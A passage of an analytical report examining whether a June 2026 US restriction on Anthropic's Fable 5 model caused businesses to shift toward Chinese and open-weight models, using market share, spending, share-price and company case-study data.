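The release dates support the article's text rather than its headline. Cohere released North Mini Code three days before the order. Kimi K2.7-Code came out on 12 June, the day of the order. In Beijing, where Moonshot is based, that day ended at noon Washington time, more than five hours before Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic, so the model came out first unless Moonshot's release date is in American time. Even if the letter came first, Moonshot could not have trained and tested a trillion-parameter model in the remaining hours of that day.

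For the same reason, Zhipu must have built GLM-5.2 before the order. It may still have chosen the launch date in response to the order. It launched its flagship on a Saturday without benchmark results, weights or a standalone API, which could mean that it brought the launch forward by a few days while the order was in the news. But many developers release models in stages, and Zhipu's promise to publish the weights within a week suggests that they were nearly ready. The order could have moved the launch by days at most, and it cannot explain why a Chinese company had an open-weight model of this quality to launch in mid-June.

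### How Zhipu used the order in its publicity

Zhipu used the order to sell the model. Its founder, Jie Tang, announced GLM-5.2 on X on 13 June under the heading "GLM-5.2 is Fully Open, Frontier Intelligence Belongs to Everyone", according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026). The launch note argued that frontier intelligence should not belong only to people a government allows to use it. The New Stack adds that Zhipu timed the release to 5:21 pm, the same time Anthropic had received the order the day before. This detail may be unreliable, because the article also misstates Fable 5's age as nine days when it was three.

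"Fully open" was premature, because nobody outside Zhipu could download the weights until three days later. The Context thought the appeal to security of supply was open developers' strongest argument, but advised readers not to move important systems to GLM-5.2 until the weights and independent tests were available.

In the model card published with the weights, Zhipu promises "no regional limits, technical access without borders". A Chinese developer had reason to advertise this even without the order from Washington, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered its models in China before June, as Fortune (2026) points out. The promise also sounds like a reply to the order, which gave Zhipu an example that customers in France or South Korea could relate to as well.

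### Zhipu's share price

Shares in Zhipu, which is listed in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology, rose 33% from HK$1,097 at the close on Friday 12 June to HK$1,457 at the close on Monday 15 June. They had been up by as much as 48% during trading on Monday. Quartz's *Knowledge Atlas Technology stock jumped as much as 48% Monday* (2026) attributed the rally to the order.

The timing makes that impossible to check from the price alone. The Hong Kong exchange closed on Friday more than 12 hours before the order reached Anthropic, and Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 before the exchange reopened on Monday. Bao reports in *Zhipu shares surge 33% as Wall Street boosts China AI bets* that Bank of America began covering Zhipu and its Chinese rival MiniMax with "buy" ratings that same Monday. Investors therefore had the order, the launch and the rating to react to in a single trading day.

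MiniMax also develops open-weight models but did not launch GLM-5.2, so if its shares had risen as much as Zhipu's, the launch would look less important. But MiniMax got a "buy" rating on the same day, so comparing the two companies could not separate the effect of the order from that of the bank's recommendation. The bank's rating of Zhipu probably does not account for the whole rise in its shares, which closed well above the bank's target of HK$1,250.

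The shares were also recovering from a steep fall, and a stock this volatile can move a long way on modest news. On 12 June they stood 45% below their late-May peak, which puts the peak at about HK$2,000. After Monday's jump they were still 27% below it, at a price investors had already paid before the order was known.

The shares then rose by even more, touching HK$2,980 in late June, more than double their close on 15 June and about 25 times the January listing price of HK$116.2, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu weighs multibillion-dollar raise after 2,000% surge*. In the meantime, Zhipu published GLM-5.2's weights and Artificial Analysis ranked it first among open models. Semafor's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu plans billion-dollar share sale amid rally* (2026) attributes the enthusiasm partly to GLM-5.2's abilities and partly to Beijing's measures to spread the use of AI and its plans to make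 it easier for AI companies to list. Fable 5 was offline throughout, so the order may have kept contributing. But a share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and Zhipu was still deeply unprofitable. Customers could also run GLM-5.2 on other companies' servers without paying Zhipu, so even a large shift to the model might not have made Zhipu much money.

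## What the usage and spending figures show

AFP based its claim of a surge on interviews with people in the AI business and on figures from the model router OpenRouter. In the version Hürriyet Daily News carried, the music entrepreneur Haitham Mengad compared Fable 5 to a drug and called the episode "a powerful moment" for seeing open source as an alternative. Oren Michels, head of Barndoor AI, said a product built on one frontier model becomes much less reliable if that model can suddenly disappear.

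Both statements describe a change in attitude. AFP does not report that Mengad or Michels moved any work to an open-weight model. Michels also said that large companies no longer buy from only one developer.

On OpenRouter, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026. The Commerce Department sent its order on 12 June, so the restrictions can have affected only the last 19 days of that period. Whether they added much to the fall depends on whether customers switched faster after 12 June than before.

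### What OpenRouter counts

OpenRouter passes customers' requests to several hundred models and publishes how many tokens each one handles. According to *State of AI*, a16z's study of this traffic, OpenRouter served more than 5 million developers in late 2025 and carried over 1 trillion tokens a day. OpenAI's API averaged about 8.6 trillion a day that October, so OpenRouter's total was roughly an eighth of that.

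Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) points out that the figures leave out developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon or runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers does not appear in them. Leaving out self-hosted models matters most here, because self-hosting gives the best protection against a cut-off. If the order pushed cautious companies to self-host, OpenRouter would not have recorded it.

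Cheng (2026) notes in *China's cheap AI flood* that OpenRouter's customers tend to be independent developers and cost-sensitive start-ups. They can change models in minutes and probably respond to a price difference sooner than a large company with a signed contract, so swings on OpenRouter are likely to be bigger than in the market as a whole.

One can date the rise of open models before the order by counting tokens, or after it by counting requests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports both tokens and text requests on OpenRouter. Google led in requests for 51 weeks until DeepSeek overtook it on 3 August. An agent on a long coding task uses far more tokens per request than a person asking a question, so a model popular with agents rises sooner in a ranking by tokens.

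### Three shares of OpenRouter's tokens

News reports about OpenRouter quote similar-sounding percentages that measure different things. AFP reports three American companies' share of all tokens. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) gives Chinese open models' share of all tokens. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) gives Chinese models' share of the tokens that American companies use, citing about 60% from Bloomberg and 63% from GuruFocus for the first week of July.

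| Share on OpenRouter | Earlier | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, of all tokens | 55% (January 2026) | 33% (June) |
| Chinese open models, of all tokens | about 2% (mid-2025) | over 50% |
| Chinese models, of US companies' tokens | under 10% (mid-2025) | 60–63% (July) |

The first two rows do not add up to 100%, partly because they leave out other developers, such as Nvidia and xAI. Most American businesses do not use OpenRouter, so the last row does not mean that they do 60% of their AI work with Chinese models.

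Venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, calculated that open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of the tokens on models named in the data. The three earlier figures don't measure this share, since some open-weight models are American.

The American companies' figure is weak evidence that fear of exclusion was not the main reason for switching. If it were, companies outside the United States should have switched the most, because the June 12 order legally barred only foreign nationals. But American companies sent at least as large a share of their tokens to Chinese models as OpenRouter's customers did overall. The evidence is weak because the figures come from different analysts and because American companies also lost Fable 5.

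### The shift before 12 June

Chinese models first overtook American ones in weekly tokens on OpenRouter in February, according to Cheng, but seem to have lost the lead for a time. Yicai Global counted the week ending 22 November as their 30th consecutive week in the lead. By that count, the run began in the week ending 3 May, almost six weeks before the order.

Tunguz's post is dated 2 June, which would place the 69.1% before the order too. But Tunguz revised the post on 17 July, so the figure may be more recent. Tunguz attributes the growth to new releases, saying that usage jumps as developers test each new model on a large scale, then settles at a higher level than before.

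Rising costs also gave customers of closed models reason to consider alternatives that spring. OpenAI raised its prices by up to 92% with GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cost much more than its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. Several American AI companies also replaced flat subscriptions with billing by the token. Hwang reported in Digital Today that corporate customers then felt the cost more directly, and that Amazon, Cisco, Uber, Walmart and Meta limited AI use or steered staff towards cheaper models.

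Access to Claude was already unreliable for technical reasons. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* described frequent outages and rate limits (caps on how much a customer can send in a given time), which occurred because Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in a year and was growing eightyfold. Companies therefore had a reason to want a back-up in May, regardless of what the government did. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* noted that platforms selling access to cheap open models were among the fastest-growing suppliers in its April spending data.

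OpenRouter's traffic changed little after the order. Total use rose from 44.6 trillion tokens to 47.1 trillion in the week ending 15 June, or about 6%, according to Hwang. However, the order covered only about the last three days of that week, and the total doesn't show which users switched to which models. Use of the platform rose far more in one week in July, by about 150%, after Tencent and Nvidia each offered an open-weight model for free, Cheng writes.

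The American companies' token volume grew even as their share fell. Yicai Global reports that OpenRouter handled 7.18 trillion tokens in a week in late November 2025. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI handled a third of the 47.1 trillion tokens in mid-June, or about 15.5 trillion, which is more than twice the November total for all companies. Most of the added usage, however, went to Chinese models.

### Vercel's monthly figures

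Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a service similar to OpenRouter called AI Gateway. Its customers mostly send traffic from finished products, so its data is a better guide to business use than OpenRouter's. Vercel publishes an index each month with the previous month's data. *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) gives the June figures below, and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives the July figures. Most of the earlier numbers also come from these two reports, but DeepSeek's share for May comes from *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). The August figures come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

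| 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | DeepSeek's share of tokens | Google's share of tokens | Anthropic's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | under 1% | nearly 40% | about 61% |
| May | – | under 4% | 17% | – | 65% |
| June | 29% | just under 4% | 22.6% | 24% | 61% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | about 25% | 10.7% | 65.1% |
| August | 56% | 14% | – | – | – |

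Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) gives an open-weight share of 28.4% for a single day, 24 June, so the figure does not show a decline from the 29% for June. By 22 August the daily share had reached 62%, and on 19 October heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that open-weight models had passed 70% for the first time.

In these figures, DeepSeek accounts for all of the rise in share from 11% to 29% between April and June. It had made about three quarters of its gain by the end of May, after it released its V4 models, which suggests that the order was not the main cause. The share then rose by 7 points in July and by 20 in August, when both restrictions were over.

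Most of the volume DeepSeek gained came from Google, whose share of tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 10.7% in July, although the government had not restricted any of its models. Vercel traces most of Google's loss in July to consumer products such as personal assistants, where customers switched to DeepSeek's models. That month, OpenAI's share rose from 10.3% to 12.8%, and Anthropic's fell by only about two points. If customers had been leaving because of the restrictions, Anthropic should have lost the most and Google the least. Even if the order made every American developer look risky, that would not explain why customers left Google but stayed with OpenAI and Anthropic.

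The order may have temporarily reduced Anthropic's share of spending. The share fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, when Fable 5 was offline for more than half the month, and returned to 65% in July, when Fable 5 accounted for 13.2% of all spending on the gateway. But the share was also about 61% in April, before Fable 5 existed, so the dip may be ordinary variation.

#### Fable 5's customers before and after

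On Vercel, Fable 5 received 22 requests for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8 in its first four days. When it returned on 1 July after the shutdown, its daily volume went back almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had not used it before.

The first period lasted four days and the second a month, so many more teams had time to try the model in July. Even if all the June teams had come back, they could have been a small minority. Vercel did not publish the share of June teams that returned, so the figure does not show whether the shutdown drove them away.

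#### How Vercel defines open-weight use

Vercel's token and spending figures cover only four Chinese developers that serve their own models on the gateway: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai (Zhipu). The figures exclude open-weight models such as Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, so they understate the open-weight share.

The definition also suggests that much of this growth was in services that the Chinese developers ran themselves. Customers mainly concerned about security of supply would more likely have started with an independent host.

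### Why a large share of tokens can be a small share of spending

Open-weight models accounted for 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August but 14% of the spending, because they cost less per token.

Suppose a company pays $560 a month to send 40 million tokens to a closed model, at $14 per million. It then sets up an agent to sort customers' emails, which sends another 60 million tokens a month to an open-weight model at $1 per million. This adds $60 to the monthly bill, bringing it to $620. The open-weight model now handles 60% of the company's tokens but accounts for just under 10% of its spending.

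If open-weight models have a share *t* of the tokens and cost a fraction *p* of the closed models' price per token, their share of spending is *tp* / (*tp* + 1 − *t*). The same formula gives *p* when both shares are known. Vercel's figures imply that an open-weight token cost about a tenth as much as a closed one in June and about a sixth as much in July. The ratio rose because customers had begun to use more expensive open-weight models.

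The closed model's developer earns $560 from this company both before and after the change, although its share of the company's tokens falls from 100% to 40%. A developer's token share can therefore fall steeply without any loss of revenue. This is roughly what happened to Anthropic on Vercel's gateway, where total spending rose by 74% between May and July and Anthropic's share of that spending stayed above 60%.

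Vercel calculates spending from developers' published prices, so its figures don't reflect private discounts. If large customers pay less than the list price for Claude, Anthropic's real share is somewhat lower.

### What companies paid for

Ramp, an expense-management company, tracks what American businesses on its platform buy by card and invoice. It cannot see directly which models they use, so as a rough substitute it counts the businesses that pay for model-serving platforms. These platforms offer many models, including open and Chinese ones, through one account.

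| 2026 | Pay for a model-serving platform (of businesses that spend on AI) | Pay Anthropic (of all businesses) | Pay OpenAI (of all businesses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.5% | – | – |
| June | 5.8% | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| July | 6.1% | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| August | 6.4% | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| October | – | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The January and June figures come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), the July figures from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, the August figures from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), and the October figures from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

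The share of businesses paying for a model-serving platform rose by about 0.25 percentage points a month from January to June, and by 0.3 points a month in July and August. The pace hardly changed after the restrictions, and the small difference could come from rounding. Anthropic gained 1.4 points in June, when it switched off its best models.

Ramp's data are also evidence that companies were using open models alongside American ones rather than in place of them. In June, 96.4% of the businesses that used model-serving platforms also paid OpenAI, Anthropic or both. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times as much as the typical business that spent anything on AI. Companies buying AI for the first time still bought from the American developers.

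The proxy can both overcount and undercount open-weight use. Model-serving platforms also sell closed models, so some of the 6.4% may not use open-weight models. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines pays no such platform, so it isn't counted. The customer counts also don't measure spending, so a company that cut its Anthropic bill in half would still count as an Anthropic customer. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue.

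Median spending among the top 1% of spenders fell by 9.7% in August. Ramp attributes this to summer holidays, to price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic, and to companies making cheaper American models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet the default. It says open and Chinese models did not drive the decline. By October the top 1% were spending more than before the drop.

Ramp also found that Fable 5 sold poorly in its first month back. It made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there, while GPT-5.6 Sol, at about half the price, made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. Ramp concludes that Fable 5 costs more than most businesses will pay. That is probably right, but fear of a second shutdown could also have kept buyers away, and these figures don't show which did. Fable 5 did much better on Vercel's gateway, where it ranked second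 in spending in July, behind Opus 4.8, so fear of another shutdown can't have deterred every buyer.

### Larger companies and the autumn

Big companies turned to open-weight models later. The software company Databricks publishes an index of the AI traffic that thousands of enterprises send through its systems. It measures the split between open-weight and closed models by counting tokens sent to models that Databricks hosts itself. The open-weight share rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*).

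These customers are closer than OpenRouter's to the cautious buyers who might worry about supply, and they use open weights on an American company's servers. If the restrictions had caused a rush to open weights for a safer supply, some of it should have appeared among these customers in July. The share was still small then and grew mostly over the next four months. Large companies can take months to approve a new supplier, so part of the autumn growth could be a delayed response to the June restrictions, but it could equally be due to the stronger and cheaper models that came out in the meantime. The comparison starts in July, so it doesn't show how fast the share was growing before the order.

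OpenRouter's traffic also kept growing. In the week of 7 to 13 September it carried 127 trillion tokens, of which Chinese models handled 61.2 trillion and American ones 21.8 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). By the week of 16 to 22 November the total was 210 trillion. Six of the top nine models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion tokens, while the other three were American and handled 19 trillion. Models below ninth place handled the remaining 80 trillion, so the American share of the total could have been higher than 9%.

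A week later, usage of the Chinese models on the list had risen 49% to about 166 trillion tokens, and usage of one DeepSeek model had risen from 65 trillion to 100 trillion, according to 金融界's *OpenRouter最新数据测算* (2026), an AI-generated brief on a Chinese financial site. If the brief is accurate, a cheap model's traffic can grow by about half in one week without any restriction on its American rivals.

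American models still earned more for difficult work. 陈 (2026) reports in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* that writing software was the largest category of spending on OpenRouter in November. Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of that spending, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 10.1%, a stronger result for a Chinese model than the spring's spending shares would have suggested.

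### What download counts add

Hugging Face held more than two million models by 2026, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Download counts could in principle reveal the self-hosting that routers miss, but they are a poor measure of use. A host may download GLM-5.2 once and then serve thousands of customers, while a developer's automated tests may download the same small model every night. The roughly 480,000 monthly downloads of Unsloth's compressed versions of GLM-5.2 therefore show a lot of interest in the model, but not how many people use it.

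The number of new models built on an existing one is a better sign of commitment. Constellation Research cites a Hugging Face count of more than 151,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Developers added about 180 to 210 a day during the first seven months of 2026. If the daily rate stayed in that range throughout, any jump in June or July was small. But the press recommended a different model as a substitute for Fable 5, and a company that moved to open weights for security might not publish its own version.

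### Price, free offers and better models

Buyers and analysts most often cite price as their reason for the turn to open-weight models. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, the chief executive of the software company Kong said that use of these models had surged over the previous quarter because flagship models were "too expensive". Cheng writes that OpenRouter staff told CNBC that Chinese open-weight models usually cost 60% to 90% less than Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagships.

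The largest price gaps are between different kinds of model. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $25 per million output tokens, 89 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.28, but Opus 4.8 was one of Anthropic's best models and V4 Flash is DeepSeek's cheapest. In July, Tunguz (2026) compared prices for a mix of nine input tokens to each output token and found that the median open-weight frontier model was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was about 90% cheaper.

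Customers can also save money without leaving closed models. According to Vercel, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cost about a sixth of the average price per token on the gateway and DeepSeek V4 Flash a sixteenth, so OpenAI's cheapest option cost less than three times as much as DeepSeek's model. Anthropic's cheapest model cost two thirds of the average. OpenAI's customers could switch to a smaller OpenAI model, as many did in July, but Anthropic's customers had to leave Anthropic for similar savings.

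Vercel's data show that customers were choosing cheaper models in July. The average price per token fell by 13.6%, but would have stayed about the same if customers had kept June's mix of models. Three quarters of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their mix. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average price fell by another 23.2% in August.

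A price rise offers a rough test of this explanation. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first list-price increase by an open-model developer. Even so, the open-weight share on Vercel's gateway set a record six days later and kept climbing, which suggests that customers weren't there only for the very lowest price. The price explanation could still hold, because even at 4.6 times the old price V4 Flash would cost about $1.29 per million output tokens, a small fraction of the price of Opus.

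Free offers explain some of the sharpest jumps, including the 150% rise in July. Cheng argues that Chinese developers sell models at a loss to attract customers to their parent companies' cloud services. Traffic from such offers is weak evidence of what customers would choose if they had to pay, and some of it may disappear when the offers end.

Open-weight models more than doubled their share of spending on Vercel's gateway in July, and Zhipu and Moonshot accounted for over 90% of the increase. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, so customers who wanted only the cheapest tokens had no reason to buy them. Those who did buy them evidently wanted a model good enough to handle long agentic tasks for less than Anthropic charged.

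A crude comparison of the two launches by usage ranking suggests that a good open-weight model could spread just as quickly when no American model was under restriction. GLM-5.2 came out while Fable 5 was offline and was the gateway's eleventh most used model in the last week of June. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, a week after the last restriction ended, and ranked eighth by the end of the month. GLM-5.2's daily volume grew about fiftyfold between 16 June and the end of June, while Kimi K3's tripled between its launch week and the last week of July, but these growth rates depend too much on the first day's traffic to compare.

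### Fear of losing access

Fear is harder to detect in these figures, partly because a worried customer may not change its traffic much. A company that wants a backup might open an account with an open-weight host, check that its software works there and keep using Claude. That would raise the number of customers by one but add almost no tokens.

Vercel's data show a similar pattern for GLM-5.2, whose customer numbers grew far faster than its token use in the two weeks after launch. Some of those customers may well have been preparing a back-up for Fable 5. But customers usually try a new model on a few small jobs before they trust it with large ones, so this pattern would be normal for any popular release. Vercel does not give equivalent figures for other launches.

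Heavy users also had less need for new backup models than AFP's account implies. Vercel data reported by Constellation Research show that teams making 100,000 to 1 million requests a month regularly used eight models on average, and those making more than 10 million used 35. A team that already divides its work among 35 models can keep working if it loses one. The order would have worried companies with a single supplier more, but many of those buy directly from the developer, so they do not appear in any router's data.

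Some buyers also value control for other reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, lists the ability to fine-tune a model and more assurance that a developer will not train competing products on the customer's data. These advantages existed before June. The order made control more attractive, but a company that chose an open-weight model for all these reasons could not easily say how much the order contributed.

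AFP's article describes growing interest, while its headline refers to a surge. The claim about interest is plausible and consistent with the usage data, but the claim that the restrictions fuelled a surge in use has much weaker support. Chinese models were ahead on OpenRouter before the order, and DeepSeek had made most of its early gains on Vercel's gateway by May. The number of businesses paying for model-serving platforms grew at about the same pace before and after the order, and the biggest increases came in August and the autumn. The restrictions may have added somewhat to a shift that price and new models were already driving, but their contribution is too small to measure from the published figures.

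### Data that could separate the causes

Companies that run routers and gateways could use their existing records to test more directly whether the shutdown led teams to switch to open-weight models. The most useful comparison would be between teams that used Fable 5 from 9 to 12 June and similar teams that did not. Both groups faced the same prices and could try the same new models, but only the first lost a model it was using. If the first group moved more of its work to open-weight models over the following months than the second, the shutdown would be the likely reason. However, people who adopt a model in its first four days tend to try every new model, so the analysis would have to account for how quickly the same teams had adopted earlier releases.

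Traffic by country would also help. Companies in Paris or Seoul had more to fear from the order than those in Chicago, but they faced much the same list prices. If traffic abroad shifted to open-weight models faster than US traffic did after 12 June, but not before, that would be good evidence that the restrictions mattered.

The choice of host could reveal motives too. A customer who cares only about cost will take the cheapest host, even if that is the Chinese developer's own service. One who fears a cut-off should be willing to pay more for a host in its own country, a second host in reserve or its own servers. Router data can show the use of domestic and reserve hosts. To study self-hosting, researchers would need information from cloud companies and chip suppliers, or a survey asking companies when they began planning the change, since a plan from April cannot have been a response to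 an order in June.

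## Companies and governments that looked for alternatives

Several companies have said why they moved work to open-weight models in 2026. Most cited cost, and some cited control. Timebutler is the only company in the table below whose move the press linked to the June 12 order.

| Company | What it did | Main reason | Under way before the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | Built a legal model on Alibaba's Qwen | Cost and control | Yes |
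| Harvey | Built an experimental legal model on Kimi K3 | Cost, quality and letting law firms own their models | Yes |
| AT&T | Sends easier work to open models, mostly American | Cost | Yes |
| Airbnb | Uses Qwen as one of 13 models in customer service | Speed and cost | Yes |
| Siemens | Uses DeepSeek and Zhipu models beside Western ones | Cost, customisation and flexibility | Yes |
| DoorDash | Gives simpler coding work to Kimi K2.6 | Quality and cost | Unclear |
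| Coinbase | Moved more staff to Kimi and GLM | Cost | Unclear |
| Lindy | Moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek | Cost | Unclear |
| Timebutler | Moved some work from Claude to Qwen | A wider choice of suppliers | Apparently not |

Public statements are imperfect evidence of companies' motives. Many companies are wary of advertising their use of Chinese models, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), and a company worried about its own government may prefer to cite price. Start dates are better evidence, and at least five of these nine companies were already using or developing open-weight models before 12 June.

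### The reasons companies gave

#### Thomson Reuters and Harvey

Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency and the legal database Westlaw, launched a model called Thomson on 24 August. It will first be used to review large sets of documents in CoCounsel Legal, the company's AI product for lawyers. Nolan reported that CoCounsel Legal previously used Claude for this work.

Thomson Reuters began with an open-weight Qwen model and adjusted the model's values and behaviour to produce an intermediate model called Snowdon, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*. It then trained Snowdon on its own legal, tax and news material and taught it to use the company's research tools. LawNext (2026) reported that the project cost $40 million over two years, but the last training run cost only $450,000.

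Thomson Reuters (2026) gave cost and control as its reasons for the project. In its announcement, the company also discussed "AI sovereignty", which covers how a model was trained, what biases it has, where it runs and how it protects private information. The announcement does not mention the June order, which came well over a year after the project began.

Thomson Reuters still uses closed models for other tasks in CoCounsel, and customers' administrators can switch document review to another model. The company changed its base model about half a dozen times during the project as better ones came out, so it does not depend on Alibaba.

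Harvey, a legal software company that OpenAI has backed, had built its product on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In August it presented Tenet, a version of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with further training on legal work. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes six months of research aimed at building leading legal AI on open weights and letting law firms build and own specialised models. That research also began before June.

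Harvey calls its in-house legal model, Tenet, a research preview and was still working on bringing the research into its product. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* was therefore premature in saying that Harvey had "stopped renting the thing its business depends on".

Harvey's results are promising but modest in absolute terms. On Harvey's own benchmark of long legal tasks, Tenet met every requirement in almost twice as many tasks as the original Kimi K3. The gain was 9 percentage points, which implies that Tenet fully completed only about a fifth of the tasks. The average cost barely rose, from $5.62 to $5.92 per task, according to Fireworks AI, which helped train the model. Harvey trained Tenet on tasks built the same way as those in the benchmark, which may have helped its score, although Tenet also improved on two outside benchmarks.

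#### Airbnb, Siemens and AT&T

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that the company used Qwen for customer service, according to Fortune (2026). The Lowy Institute quotes him calling the model "very good" and "also fast and cheap".

Siemens had also explained its choice before June. In March its chief executive, Roland Busch, told reporters in Beijing that Siemens developers preferred Chinese open models for some tasks because the tokens were cheaper and the models easier to customise (Chen, in *Siemens CEO says customers holding back on investments due to Iran war*). Busch was there to announce a wider partnership with Alibaba, so he had a commercial reason to praise Chinese models. After the order, Siemens told the Financial Times that it wanted "flexibility", according to Startmag's *Why DoorDash, Siemens, and Airbnb Choose Chinese AI*. Flexibility could include protection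 from a cut-off, but Siemens already had several suppliers, including Nvidia and France's Mistral.

AT&T turned to open models because of cost. Its usage grew from about 8 billion tokens a day in 2025 to more than 45 billion. It expects to send 25% to 40% of them to open models this year and eventually wants to reach 65% to 70%. Mark Austin, a vice president in its data office, said that AT&T had looked at DeepSeek and Kimi but "mostly focused on the American" models, such as Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron (Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy*).

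#### Companies that moved around the time of the order

Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* argues that the restrictions led more companies to adopt Chinese models. Its main example is the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, whose chief executive, Brian Armstrong, posted on 27 June about how the company had cut its AI spending nearly in half. Fable 5 was offline at the time, so the restrictions may have played a part, but the reason Armstrong gave was price.

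Lindy, a Californian start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, expected to save millions of dollars within months.

Timebutler is a better example of a company responding to the restrictions. Startmag, relaying the Financial Times, reports that the company began moving part of its work from Claude to Qwen to diversify its suppliers, and presents this as a result of the Fable ban. Startmag does not say how much work was involved, and Timebutler kept using Claude for the rest.

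In the same article, Ben Grinnell, head of AI at the British company Newton, says that "market perception has changed forever". By the end of the summer, however, there were few publicly documented switches to alternatives.

### How a company keeps a second supplier

A company can open an account with another developer in minutes, but moving a finished product can take much longer. In *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, Ramakrishnan (2026) suggests measuring a company's freedom to leave by the engineer-weeks it would need to move its live traffic. Ramakrishnan runs an AI insurance business that benefits when companies deploy more AI, but the measure is sensible whichever kind of model a company prefers.

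#### Routing

A company usually starts by putting a gateway between its software and the models. Each application sends requests to the gateway, which passes them to a model. Engineers can then change the model in one place instead of rewriting every application.

A router inside the gateway chooses a model for each request. In *The Tokenomics Equation*, Markus (2026) writes that AT&T's router bases this choice on expected quality, speed and price, and can change models partway through a conversation. To estimate quality, AT&T scores the choices on thousands of test tasks.

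Switching models in the middle of a conversation has a hidden cost. A model has to process the whole conversation before it writes each answer, but its host can store, or cache, the work already done. Austin said that cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, and that switching loses the cache.

Suppose an agent has built up 200,000 tokens of context on Claude Opus 4.8, which costs $5 per million input tokens. With the cache, rereading that context costs 10 cents. GLM-5.2 charges only $1.40 per million, but it has to read everything afresh, which costs 28 cents. If its host offers the same discount for cached tokens, each later turn costs about 3 cents, so the switch pays for itself after three more turns. For a conversation that is nearly finished, the expensive model is the cheaper choice. (This leaves out the cost of the answers.)

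A company that uses a router to save money can still be vulnerable to a shutdown. If the router sends all the hardest work to Fable 5, that work stops when Fable 5 becomes unavailable, unless engineers have already chosen and tested a replacement.

#### Tests on a company's own work

DoorDash built a test for its code-review system from 105 past changes to its own code, because public benchmarks are a poor guide to how a model will perform in a particular product. In this system, one model flags suspicious code and another investigates it. Engineers can replace either model and compare the results on the same test cases.

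| Scout | Reviewer | Real problems found | Weighted recall | Cost per code change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 504 | 53.6% | $3.91 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 396 | 45.8% | $2.35 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Fable 5 | 537 | 65.2% | $3.81 |

Weighted recall is the share of known problems that a system found, with serious problems counting for more. Replacing only the scout with Kimi cut the cost by 40%, but the system found about a fifth fewer problems. Adding Fable 5 as the reviewer more than made up for that loss but used up nearly all the savings.

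DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang described the combination of Kimi and Fable as far better at a lower cost. The combination did perform better in the test, but it saved only ten cents. The best result also depended on Fable 5, which the government had taken offline in June, so adding a Chinese supplier had not made DoorDash less exposed to another order against that model.

Such tests need maintenance. DoorDash found that its engineers sometimes rejected valid warnings and accepted weak ones, so it compared their judgements with those of an AI judge and settled disagreements by hand. Uber runs new benchmarks on real work every week, according to Gergely's *tech companies move to open AI models*.

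#### Moving prompts and tools

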